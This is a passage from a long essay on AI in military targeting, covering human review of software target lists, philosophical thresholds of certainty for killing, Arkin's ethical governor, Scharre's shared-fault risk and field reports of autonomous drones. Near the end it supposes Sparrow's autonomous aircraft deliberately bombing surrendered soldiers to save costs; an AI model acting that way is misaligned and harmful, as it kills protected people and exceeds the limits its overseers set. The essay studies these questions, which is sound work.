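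An army could also add false targets to the list, such as houses it knows to be civilian, and count how many the reviewers reject. Reviewers would then see mistakes more often, so they would have more reason to keep looking. The finding that people are more careful with automation when its accuracy varies supports this idea, but only indirectly. Commanders could also use the count to measure the reviewers' performance. If a team approves 40 of 50 planted houses, its approval of a real house is weak evidence that the house is military. The danger is that someone attacks a planted target, so the system would have to keep planted targets from being sent to any weapon.

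Software could also search for evidence that each target is civilian and present it as an objection to the strike. Palantir's addition to Maven after the Minab strike is meant to do this. In Holbrook's experiments, people were more willing to change an identification from enemy to civilian than the other way round, which suggests that they might listen to such objections. But reviewers may treat the absence of an objection as proof that a target is safe to attack. Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An objection that opens the newer image or the map would be more useful than a paragraph of machine-written argument, because it would give the reviewer something to check.

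### When approval changes the outcome

The helicopter pilots in Uruzgan saw the brightly coloured clothes, understood what they meant and could stop firing at once. Their check came too late for the people already hit, but it probably saved others. The officer who described checking Lavender's targets could approve or refuse them, but by his account his only check could not distinguish a civilian man from a fighter, so when he approved a target he was just accepting the software's choice.

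A short check can protect civilians if the decisive fact is already on the screen, such as a school marked on a current map, and the reviewer can reject the target. If finding that fact requires an informant or a day of surveillance, a short check can protect civilians only if the reviewer withholds approval until that work is done. A commander who counts every unfinished check as an approval removes this protection.

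Armed forces can test whether their reviewers make a difference by comparing the share of targets they refuse with the software's known error rate. If 10% of the software's recommendations are mistakes and the reviewers refuse only 1% of all targets, they approve at least nine out of every ten mistakes.

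## How sure must an attacker be before killing is permissible?

Even careful reviewers rarely remove all doubt about a target, so somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. The law presumes that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian, but it sets no numerical threshold for doubt. Philosophers who have proposed answers disagree mainly about whether a large enough military gain can make up for weak evidence.

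### The simplest threshold

Suppose an attacker must either strike now or let the target go for good. Call the probability that the target is legitimate p, the benefit of stopping a real target B, and the harm of wrongly killing a civilian H. If letting the target go counts as zero, the expected value of a strike, meaning its average result over many similar cases, is:

pB − (1 − p)H

This is above zero only if:

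p > H/(H + B)

If H is nine times B, the attacker must be more than 90% sure. Other ratios give other thresholds.

| Harm of a wrongful killing (H) | Confidence the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| 99 times the benefit | Over 99% |
| 9 times the benefit | Over 90% |
| 4 times the benefit | Over 80% |
| Equal to the benefit | Over 50% |
| One-ninth of the benefit | Over 10% |

In the last row the target would be so valuable that an attacker could shoot someone who was 85% likely to be a civilian. Many people think that no military gain could justify this, because civilians have a right not to be killed. Just war theory, the traditional theory of the morality of war, supports this view. As *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) explains, it can forbid a tactic that targets civilians even if that tactic has the best outcome.

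Choosing a bigger H doesn't meet this objection, since a big enough B can always outweigh it. An infinite H would be too strict, because it would rule out every attack that involves any doubt, and soldiers almost always have some. People who believe in such rights therefore need a rule that allows for doubt without giving the civilian's life a finite value that B can outweigh.

### A minimum that no benefit can lower

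Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, proposes a rule of this kind. He criticises what he calls the "Balancing Approach", in which the certainty a soldier needs depends on the military and humanitarian stakes. The formula above is a simple version of this approach. Haque objects that balancing leaves out the moral differences between killing people and letting them die, and between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally. He argues that in some situations it would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are almost certainly civilians.

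Haque's alternative, which he also defends in his book *Law and Morality at War*, forbids soldiers to intentionally kill anyone they believe to be a civilian, or do not reasonably believe to be a combatant, whatever they would gain by it. Beyond this minimum, how certain they must be before they may fire depends on the harm a mistake would cause, with extra weight given to harm from killing because killing is worse than letting die. In a planned operation against someone who poses no immediate threat, they need conclusive reason to believe the person is a combatant, except in rare cases.

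Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, accepts a minimum level of certainty for killing but would define it by the evidence, because relying on beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems. For example, two soldiers watching the same video may believe different things. She would ask whether the evidence makes it more likely than not that the target is a combatant. She also accuses Haque of double-counting the difference between killing and letting die by applying it again above the minimum. Even if he may apply it again, she thinks it should carry little weight there, because soldiers have special duties to protect one another.

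Haque could answer that the minimum and the extra margin serve different purposes. The minimum rules out attacks on people who are probably civilians, but someone who is 55% likely to be a fighter would pass it, and a 45% risk of killing a civilian needs a much stronger justification than a modest military gain. This answer seems right for planned attacks. Ferzan's point about evidence is easier to apply to software, because software produces estimates but has no beliefs to judge as reasonable.

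Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* raises a different worry, that a threshold's result can depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose a rule lets an attacker ignore any possibility less likely than 1%, and there is an 8% chance that a man carrying a tube is a civilian. He might be a plumber, a surveyor, a fisherman or one of seven other kinds of civilian, each with a probability of 0.8%. The attacker could then ignore each of the ten possibilities, and so ignore the whole 8% chance that the man is a civilian. Haque's minimum is less vulnerable to this problem because the law already fixes the relevant division between civilians and lawful targets.

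Lazar thinks people who believe in rights can use expected values, as long as the numbers measure how strongly moral reasons count for or against an act. H can then include the victim's rights and the special wrong of killing. He rejects the rule that people must always choose the option with the highest expected value, so an attacker could be free to hold fire even when the sum favours a strike. His approach allows the bottom row of the table in principle, but if H properly reflects a person's right to life, hardly any military target would be valuable enough to reach it. Haque's minimum also protects civilians from a commander who exaggerates the value of the target.

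### Why taking a bigger risk is a graver wrong

*Risky Killing* (Lazar, 2017) argues that killing an innocent person is itself worse when the risk of doing so was higher. Lazar imagines a demolition worker, Allie, who blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, checks have left only a 1% chance that anyone is there. In another, Allie hears a voice, which could be a television, and the chance is 80%. The usual view, which Lazar rejects, is that Allie is more to blame in the second version but the killings are equally wrong.

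One of Lazar's reasons is respect. By going ahead at an 80% risk of killing an innocent person, Allie treats avoiding that death as worth at most 1.25 times her commercial gain. At a 1% risk, the limit is 100 times. A similar ratio applies to an attacker, who benefits only if the target is real. Someone who fires when 92% confident treats a wrongful killing as at most 11.5 times as bad as success would be good, and someone who fires when 60% confident treats it as at most 1.5 times as bad. His other reason is security. People are safer if others would refuse to endanger them in a wide range of circumstances, and someone willing to proceed at an 80% risk leaves far more of their survival to luck than someone who would accept only 1%.

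He extends the argument to mistaken identity with a case that resembles several real strikes. Allie hears that a sniper is shooting at a rally and sees Bruce on the roof with what looks like a rifle. It is actually a camera with a long lens. If she kills him after a dim glimpse, thinking it only 20% likely that he is the sniper, she wrongs him more than if a telescope and a radio report had made her 99% sure.

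Lazar rejects the objection that odds cannot matter when a killing is intentional. He imagines a man who loads a revolver with 1,000 chambers, spins the barrel and shoots someone dead. Had the victim survived, most people would agree that loading 999 bullets wronged them more than loading one, and Lazar sees no reason why their death should cancel that complaint. Tadros, in *The Moral Distinction Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, disputes Lazar's wider claim that killing noncombatants is almost always worse than killing combatants. He prefers a narrower principle that covers only intentional killing by people with just aims. The argument about odds can hold without the wider claim.

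Deciding whose estimate of the risk should count is harder. Lazar uses the killer's own sincere estimate, so an officer who never opened the newer satellite image and sincerely put the risk at 1% would commit a lesser wrong than one who looked and knew it was 80%. He allows that the first officer may also have acted wrongly by not finding out, which is consistent with the legal duty to verify.

### Taking risks to find out

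Finding out whether civilians are present can be dangerous. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) discusses Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War whose job was to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. He shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, even though Germans might have come out shooting. Walzer thinks we should expect this of soldiers. He argues that not intending to kill civilians is too easy a standard, so soldiers must also take active steps to spare them and accept some risk in doing so.

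Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, puts invented numbers on the case. If Germans are in the cellar, a warning gives Richards a 50% chance of death or injury. If only one occupied cellar in ten holds Germans, his average risk per warning is 5%. Without a warning, civilians in a cellar are certain to be killed or hurt, so Luban says that by staying silent Richards would shift risk to them at a ratio of 20 to 1. The ratio falls to 18 to 1 after allowing for the 10% chance that no civilians are there. Luban thinks that accepting such ratios means treating civilian lives as worth far less than soldiers' lives.

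The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and General Amos Yadlin object that soldiers are citizens too, often conscripts, and that a state owes them more protection than it owes civilians on the enemy's side who are outside its control. Walzer and Avishai Margalit reply by imagining a captured kibbutz where the hostages are first Israelis, then friendly American visitors, then American protesters, and finally Lebanese villagers. They think soldiers should take the same risks in every case. Luban adds that an army has a special duty to protect its own people from the enemy, but that anyone who causes violence has a duty to protect innocent people from it. This seems a good answer to Kasher and Yadlin, since the civilians in these cases need protection from the army's own weapons.

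The demand that soldiers take risks to spare civilians has limits. Margalit and Walzer do not ask soldiers to take suicidal risks or risks that would make the mission impossibly difficult, and Luban thinks a 50% chance of death or injury would be too much to ask of Richards. According to McMahan, the dominant view in the just war tradition is that soldiers must, up to a point, accept a greater risk to themselves than they would otherwise impose on civilians. Haque would also excuse soldiers from extra precautions that endanger them substantially more than they protect civilians, but only once the soldiers have reached the required certainty about the target.

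### What waiting is worth

The simple threshold assumes that the attacker must strike now or never, but often there is time for another look. Take B = 1, H = 9 and p = 0.92, so that the target just clears the 90% threshold. An immediate strike is worth:

0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 9 = 0.20

Now suppose the attacker can wait for a drone to get a better view. There is a 0.8 probability that the view settles the target's identity, and a 0.3 probability that the target gets away in the meantime. If the target is still there and proves to be real, the attacker strikes and gains 1. If it proves to be civilian, the attacker holds fire and loses nothing. If the view settles nothing, the attacker is back at 92% and a strike is worth 0.20. Waiting is therefore worth:

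0.7 × (0.8 × 0.92 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.20) ≈ 0.54

So waiting is worth more than twice as much as striking now, even though the target passed the threshold. It also cuts the chance of killing a civilian by mistake from 8% to about 1%. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better unless the chance of losing the target exceeds about 74%. An attacker who asks only whether the evidence is good enough to strike can therefore kill a civilian they would have spared by waiting a few more minutes.

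A real threat to other people can make striking now better than waiting. Suppose the target, if it is a real rocket launcher, will fire at a town during the wait, and preventing this is worth another 0.5. Striking now is then worth 0.92 × 1.5 − 0.72 = 0.66, compared with 0.54 for waiting. Striking now is better if the extra benefit exceeds about 0.37. A very valuable target can also justify an immediate strike. If B is 3, striking now is worth 2.04 and waiting about 1.83.

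These sums weight the threat by p, the probability that the target is real. The crew of the Vincennes felt certain they were under attack when they were not, so their sense of urgency was not evidence about the aircraft. A commander should estimate p from evidence about the target before considering what harm a delay would cause.

### Doubt about the target and doubt about the people nearby

An 8% chance that the man in the yard is a civilian and an 8% chance that a fragment kills a neighbour both mean 0.08 expected civilian deaths, but Haque and Lazar think the two risks differ morally. If the man is a civilian, the attacker intentionally kills someone who should never have been a target. The neighbour's death would be a side effect, which the rule of proportionality may permit. Lazar also thinks the wrong of killing an innocent target grows faster and faster as the likelihood of innocence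 rises, while the wrong of killing through a risky act grows roughly in proportion to the risk of death.

The formula can include both kinds of doubt. If n is the expected number of bystanders killed and K is the harm of each death, the attacker needs:

p > (H + nK)/(H + B)

Here B is still 1, H is still 9, and K is also 9. If the strike would kill 0.1 bystanders on average, the threshold rises from 90% to 99%. At 0.12 bystanders it passes 100%, so the attack would be wrong even if the attacker were certain about the target. If a bystander's death counts half as much as the intentional killing of a civilian, 0.1 expected deaths raise the threshold to 94.5%.

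An attacker therefore needs to check separately what the target is and who else the strike might kill. A sharper image of a vehicle may show what it is but not who sleeps next door. American planners' casualty cut-off value covers only the people next door. Some evidence bears on both questions, though. Children playing in a yard are possible victims, and their presence also makes it less likely that the yard is a rocket base.

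### Small risks over thousands of attacks

A risk that seems small in one attack may kill many people over a long campaign. American forces hit about 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. If each target had only just cleared a 99% threshold, about 130 would have been mistakes. A commander who ignored any risk below 1% could approve 13,000 attacks, each with a 0.9% risk of a mistake, and so ignore about 117 expected mistakes. This is Lazar's problem of dividing up possibilities again, and it means that even very small risks have to count in full.

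Counting every mistake does not by itself require a cap on the total. If each attack is worth its risk, the benefits add up along with the mistakes. A cap could stop a justified attack, such as one on a launcher about to fire, because earlier attacks had already reached it. Planners might also treat the cap as a number of mistakes they were entitled to make.

But the sum leaves out some problems that a cap could catch. Later targets are often less valuable than earlier ones, so the threshold should rise during a campaign, and staff who keep using the old one will approve attacks that are no longer worth the risk. Mistakes may also share a cause. Suppose a program has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would make it wrong about one target in ten. Over 1,000 attacks, the average is 10 mistakes, the same as if each attack carried an independent 1% risk, but the possible fault creates a 10%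 chance of about 100 mistakes.

Repeated risks can also fall on the same people. If a shepherd crosses a patrolled valley 50 times, and each time has a 0.5% chance of being mistaken for a fighter and killed by a weapon, his chance of dying is about 22%. The people running the weapon may think each crossing is safe enough, but over a season his life depends heavily on luck, which is what Lazar means by insecurity.

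A total is probably most useful as a signal to stop and investigate. An army that expects 10 mistakes in 1,000 attacks and confirms 15 in the first 300 has good reason to suspend the software and look for a common fault, while still defending people against attacks under way. This works only if somebody looks for the mistakes, because an army that badly undercounts them would reach its limit far too late. Just Security cites an investigation by Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, who found that one in five coalition strikes they examined in northern Iraq killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged.

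### What a machine would need

Someone has to make the moral choice of what threshold a machine uses. Engineers can measure how often a program recognises a launcher, but no test can measure how much worse it is to kill a civilian than to let a launcher escape. A designer who sets the threshold at 90% assumes that it is nine times as bad, and applies that ratio to every target. Lazar notes that engineers already base artificial agents on probability and decision theory, and warns that unless philosophers develop an alternative, all such agents will be consequentialist, judging acts only by their outcomes.

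Luban prefers that headquarters decide how much risk soldiers must take, because officers there can reflect more calmly and are not weighing their own lives against someone else's. The same reasoning favours setting a machine's minimum level of certainty well before a battle and not letting local commanders lower it. A commander who knows the area could still raise it, for instance near a market. The officials who set the minimum should have to state the ratio it implies and defend it. If Lazar is right about disrespect, the people who accept a low minimum can show it even though the software cannot.

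The machine also has to estimate p, and its confidence score may not be a true probability. A score is calibrated if, among targets that score 95%, about 95% are real. Suppose only 80% are. With B = 1 and H = 9, the machine will calculate that a strike is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50, but it is actually worth 0.80 − 1.80 = −1.00. A 90% threshold would not prevent the strike, because the machine's score is 95%.

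Calibration can also fail after a successful test. Where fighters are rarer than they were in the test data, the same score means a lower probability that the target is a fighter, as the earlier example of the district with 20 fighters suggests. Enemies also adapt. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) observes that weaker armed groups have learned to benefit from looking like civilians. An army would therefore need to check scores against confirmed results from the place where it is using the weapon. Until it has enough results, it can't know whether the scores meet the required level of certainty.

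Haque's duty to hold fire applies at least as strongly to a weapon that can't meet his standard. The danger to soldiers that might excuse a hasty shot is often absent when the weapon is unmanned, unless troops nearby depend on it. The machine must also be able to hold fire. A munition that circles until its fuel runs out needs somewhere safe to come down. Otherwise its designers may be tempted to let it dive on the best match it has found, which could be a poor one.

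The formula lowers the threshold for a machine guarding a ship or a town against missiles, because the benefit of stopping a missile is very high. This partly answers the objection that such a machine would let a missile through if it held fire whenever it was unsure. Haque's minimum would still rule out firing at an aircraft that was probably an airliner. The machine would also need evidence before treating something as a missile, so it could not use a default like the "unknown assumed enemy" label in the Iran Air case.

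## Would machines make fewer fatal mistakes than people?

How certain an attacker must be is a separate question from whether people or machines are better at reaching that certainty. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks autonomous weapons could eventually follow the laws of war more closely than soldiers do. He expects them to make mistakes, but fewer than people make.

Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire and risk destruction when a soldier unsure of what he is facing might shoot first to stay alive. It feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge. Through-wall radar might show it people whom soldiers would miss, and it could combine information from many sources faster than a person. It need not suffer from scenario fulfilment, the misperception that may have affected the crew of the Vincennes.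 A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, which might deter some of them.

Arkin supports his low opinion of human conduct with a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had hit or kicked noncombatants or damaged property unnecessarily, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had killed or injured an innocent noncombatant. Angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat people.

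The survey is good evidence that anger leads to abuse, but it provides little evidence about honest mistakes. A machine without anger would still have misread the old database entry for the school in Minab. Arkin's point about self-preservation fits more of the known errors. The soldiers in Kunar and the captain of the Vincennes fired partly because they thought they were in danger, and an unmanned weapon could have waited. This advantage shrinks when the weapon guards people, as a Phalanx gun does.

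### A software check on lethal force

Arkin and his colleagues designed a program called an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the parts of the robot that would carry it out, and it works in four steps:

1. It turns sensor data, maps and orders into statements such as "the target is in the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
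2. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the mission's rules. A single match blocks the attack.
3. It checks that the mission's rules require an attack on this kind of target. If they don't, it blocks the attack.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least harm to civilians. If even that does more harm than the target's importance allows, it blocks the attack.

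The team tried the program on a simulated drone. In one run, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because it classed the cemetery as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a point where the drone could release a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The designers had made up the figures for the weapons' effects and for how much harm each target could justify.

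These runs show that software can apply fixed rules to the facts it is given. The designers assumed that the robot could identify its targets accurately. If the map had left out the cemetery, the rule about cultural property would not have stopped the attack. Similarly, a governor using the American database would have treated the Minab school as part of a naval base. With a current public map as a second source, the same program might have blocked that strike.

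For the plan to work in war, a robot would have to be at least as good as soldiers at telling active fighters from civilians, the wounded and people who are surrendering. It would also need a reliable measure of its own uncertainty. Engineers would have to translate the law into a form a computer can use within seconds, and make sure no part of the robot could bypass the legal check. Arkin lists most of these requirements among the "daunting problems" that remain.

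Arkin's later claims are modest. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he describes the research as "baby-steps" and expects machines to outperform soldiers only in narrow situations, "not soon and not easily". He opposed a ban as premature but supported a moratorium until such weapons meet international standards. The US Army's research office helped pay for the work. Arkin told Hyman, a science writer, that researchers hand in such a project and "get little or no feedback", so he did not know whether the Pentagon would use it. He told Robohub that his laboratory later developed a version of the governor for health care.

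An army could equip a human-piloted drone with a program that can only block attacks. The program might stop some of the crew's mistakes, and the crew could still reject bad targets. This would provide part of the benefit Arkin hopes for without making the drone autonomous.

### When every weapon has the same fault

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accepts for the sake of argument that an autonomous weapon works properly in most conditions. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he asks how much damage it could do when it doesn't. The answer depends on how long the weapon can keep attacking before somebody stops it. He compares four anti-radar weapons, two of them hypothetical, that could all use the same sensor and recognition software.

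| Weapon | What a person approves | What happens if the software mistakes civilian objects for radars |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A launch at a known or likely radar | It can hit only what lies in a small area during a flight of about four and a half minutes |
| Harpy, a circling munition | A launch into a wide area | It can search for over two and a half hours but hits only one target |
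| Drone that asks permission | Each target | The operator can reject the wrong targets |
| Fully autonomous drone | The mission | It can attack one wrong target after another until its missiles run out |

An army may have hundreds of copies of a weapon, all running the same software, so they can all make the same mistake. Scharre notes that people in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make an identical mistake. Recognition software tends to fail in conditions its makers never tested, and an enemy who learns how to trigger such a failure can trigger it in every copy.

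Suppose an army makes 500 attacks in a campaign. If people choose the targets and have an independent 2% chance of error each time, they will make 10 mistakes on average, and more than 20 in fewer than one campaign in 500. Now suppose an autonomous system chooses the targets, with a 99% chance of making no mistakes and a 1% chance of a fault that causes a mistake in every attack.

| Who or what chooses | Average mistakes | Usual result | Worst case |
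|---|---|---|---|
| People, with independent errors | 10 | 4 to 16 | 500 in theory, but practically impossible |
| System with a possible shared fault | 5 | 0 | 500 |

If all that matters is the average number of civilians killed, the army should use the system. But it would need to know that the chance of a fault is 1%. At 2% the system is no better than people, and at 3% it averages 15 mistakes. Experience is a poor guide to such a rare event, because a system with a 2% chance of failing in each campaign has an 82% chance of getting through ten campaigns without a failure. To rule out a 2% chance with the 95% confidence scientists commonly require, the army would need 149 campaigns without a failure.

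Stopping early helps far more. If the army notices the fault after 50 attacks and withdraws the system, the worst case falls to 50 mistakes and the average to 0.5. This works only if somebody checks the results quickly, and it doesn't help if all 500 weapons are already in the air.

Supervisors may also take a long time to understand what has gone wrong. Scharre cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took eight minutes to find a wrongly closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find another that was stuck open. He draws on Charles Perrow's theory that rare failures, or "normal accidents", become inevitable over time in complex systems where one fault quickly sets off another.

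But people's errors are less independent than Scharre suggests. The officials who approved the Minab strike all relied on one wrong entry, and Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same machine. An army whose officers use one decision-support system can repeat a shared fault hundreds of times, even with a person approving every attack. Once somebody finds a fault in software, engineers can correct every copy, whereas an army has to teach each new group of soldiers the same lesson. Scharre's argument is therefore strongest against large numbers of identical weapons that nobody can recall, and weaker against a few that an army introduces slowly and checks after each use.

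### Real soldiers and imagined machines

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps negative emotions under control. Decades of psychological research show that bias, emotion and physical limits distort people's decisions, especially in danger. He concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before machines comply with the law better than soldiers ever have.

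His critics say he idealises the machine instead. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, want human violence compared with autonomous violence as it actually occurs, not with "an imagined system of perfect rationality". They point out that developers tend to build and test these systems on small samples of data, some of it artificial or unsuitable.

In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) proposes a narrower test, under which a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if it can prove that the weapon would comply with the law there at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks machines could soon pass this test in the air and at sea, but that passing it in close fighting in a crowded city may take decades or never happen. The test is much easier to defend than his prediction because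 it does not depend on how fast the technology improves.

Heller also argues that the law suits machines because it relies mostly on visible signs. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he intends, and someone who wants to surrender has to raise his hands or wave a white flag. Telling a tank from a pickup truck, in his view, is the same task for a person and a computer. He admits exceptions, such as two boys playing with toy guns. But many of the documented mistakes involved targets with no reliable visible sign. Zemari Ahmadi drove an ordinary white car, and the compound near Raqqa was probably a cotton gin. Heller's argument is therefore stronger for attacks on warships than for attacks on houses or people in civilian clothes.

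He notes that machines can practise in far more situations than soldiers, who have to eat and sleep, and that no exercise can expose a soldier to a realistic fear of death. Engineers training machines have to reproduce the battlefield conditions that make recognition software fail, though not the fear. More practice runs don't help much if none of them include those conditions.

Bo, who also wrote a reply to Heller, doubts that anyone can compare machines with people without statistics on how often people make targeting mistakes. Heller calls this a legitimate concern but points to laboratory studies and to records of how accurately soldiers shoot. Those records show only whether soldiers hit the person they aimed at, so they can't be used to count how often soldiers aimed at the wrong person.

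### Autonomous weapons in the field

In Ukraine and Russia, autonomy has spread mainly because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator. Many Ukrainian drones have a "target lock", according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays an account by Business Insider. A person chooses and marks the target on the video, and the drone then follows it and attacks even if the signal fails. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said all systems in use still have a human in the loop "to a large extent".

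A drone with a target lock is not a fully autonomous weapon system, because a person has selected the target. If the drone loses its signal, the lock may prevent it from crashing somewhere else, but it also means that nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car then pulls up.

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in trucks. Ukraine said that drones that lost their signal used AI to stay on a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets. It claimed hits on 41 aircraft in the whole operation. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described a method in which an operator guides a drone to an area, where it finds and identifies the target itself. He warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

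Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports a claim by Ukraine's defence ministry that these strikes increased tenfold in 2026. The figure does not show how many strikes hit the right target or harmed civilians. The ministry also ran large trials in which each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. A hit shows that a drone can find its target, but only a trial that includes civilian vehicles can show how often it attacks the wrong one.

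A Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians, according to an article in Asia Times that cites the New York Times. The Russians had programmed it to fly to the station, and as it approached, its software selected the exact point to hit, probably some propane tanks. The drone may have worked as its makers intended, so these deaths are not evidence of a recognition error.

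Russian drones with autonomous guidance also struck Kyiv on 2 December, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. She writes that analysts think Russia is using daytime attacks to train and calibrate its autonomous systems, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. This does not establish that the drones did so in Kyiv that day. Heller has the same reservation about two older drones, the Russian Lancet and the Ukrainian Punisher. Both can attack without human intervention, but people normally supervise them, so it is unclear whether either has ever fought fully autonomously.

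The best-known disputed case comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had hunted down retreating fighters in 2020 with weapons that included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. The panel said these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the Kargu-2 cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. The panel did not say whether a Kargu-2 had killed anyone autonomously, and it gave no error rate, so the case is evidence that such a weapon was on the battlefield but not of how accurate it was.

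Defensive systems have a longer record. The US Navy's description of Phalanx covers what the gun does by itself but gives no error rate. Patriot's two mistaken shots in 2003 give an error rate of 18% per engagement. Scharre adds that with 60 batteries in the field, the system had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so its error rate per observation was tiny. Both rates are correct, so supporters and critics can each cite the one that suits them. Both rates also combine a shot that a person authorised with one that a battery fired automatically, and neither measures harm to civilians.

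### What a fair comparison requires

To find out whether machines make fewer mistakes, researchers would have to give people and machines the same missions. A gun that defends a ship in open water has an easier task than a patrol in a town, so its lower error rate would prove little. Both would also need the same information and the same time to decide. If the machine had a current map and the people had an old one, the difference in maps could explain why the machine made fewer mistakes.

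A test comparing autonomous weapons with people should give the people good software, since the realistic alternative to an autonomous weapon is often a crew with a decision-support system. Testing against unaided soldiers would make the weapon look better than it should. Scharre argues for teams of people and machines, which he calls "centaur" systems, because they combine a computer's speed with a person's ability to handle surprises.

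The researchers would have to count harm to civilians, on the ground where possible. Khan's visits to bombed sites in Iraq and Syria showed how much the military missed when it judged strikes from video. They would also need to record the attacks that each side declined to make. CNA's figure for misidentification in Afghanistan is a share of the casualties. It doesn't measure how often soldiers identify people wrongly, because nobody counted the civilians they correctly left alone.

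Researchers could meet some of these conditions by replaying recorded missions whose outcomes are known from later investigations. Crews and machines would see the same video and files and have the same number of minutes to decide. If people were wrong in 2% of missions and the machine in 1%, a standard calculation shows that researchers would need about 2,300 missions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even that many replays wouldn't show what a machine would have seen if it had flown closer, and they might not include a rare shared fault.

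Arkin's simulation, the field reports from Ukraine and Patriot's record in 2003 all fail to meet these conditions. The simulation involved no human crews, the reports do not compare error rates, and the Patriot figures do not show what people would have done with the same radar picture. The experiments with cadets and volunteers measured how people respond to random advice, so they cannot show how well a real weapon would have chosen. Machines may already be better than people at some narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that they make fewer fatal mistakes across the situations in which armies would use them.

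### Fewer mistakes per attack, but more attacks

Even a convincing test would compare mistakes per attack, but the number of deaths also depends on the number of attacks. Suppose people make 500 attacks and err in 2% of them, making 10 mistakes. If a machine errs in only 1%, but its low cost leads the army to make 1,500 attacks, it will make 15 mistakes. If the error rate halves but the number of attacks more than doubles, the number of mistakes rises.

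Armies have good reasons to attack more often with autonomous weapons. Their own soldiers are safer, and UNIAN reports that Ukraine hopes autonomy will let one person control many systems. Israel's experience with the Gospel, a decision-support system, suggests how quickly the number of targets can grow. The tenfold rise in Ukraine's AI-guided strikes is weaker evidence that attacks become more frequent, because many of these drones may have replaced other weapons. If a guided drone replaces an artillery barrage against the same target, civilians may be safer even though AI-guided strikes increase.

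Cheaper and safer attacks may also make it easier to start a war. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons and thinks critics understate it. They usually argue that democracies will fight more readily when fewer of their own soldiers die. He adds that weapons which spare civilians would remove another source of reluctance. He replies that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, so the objection applies to modern warfare in general. But people would still die in any additional war that autonomous weapons made easier to start.

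A single mistake could also start a war. Scharre imagines an armed autonomous drone patrolling a tense border and attacking a military target that would be lawful in wartime, although nobody had decided to start fighting. In a test of target recognition, that attack would be scored as correct.

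## Would it be wrong to let even an accurate machine decide to kill?

Suppose a weapon could choose its targets as accurately as the best soldier would with the same information. It could tell fighters from civilians, recognise people who are surrendering and estimate harm to bystanders as well as a careful planner. No army has shown that it has such a weapon. But if using it would still be wrong, the reason can't be that it makes more mistakes than people do.

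Many objections to autonomous weapons rest on technical shortcomings, which engineers may one day fix. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains that the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection that would still hold after such fixes, so they based theirs on the reasons for which a weapon kills. Other philosophers argue that nobody would be responsible for an autonomous weapon's wrongful killings, or that its attacks would violate the dignity of the people it killed.

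### Who answers for a wrongful killing?

A responsibility gap is a wrongful harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The best-known argument that autonomous weapons create such gaps comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Its sensors and orders contain no error. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues:

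1. A war can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths it causes, especially those of civilians.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills wrongly, it is unfair to blame its programmers or its commander, and the machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
3. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

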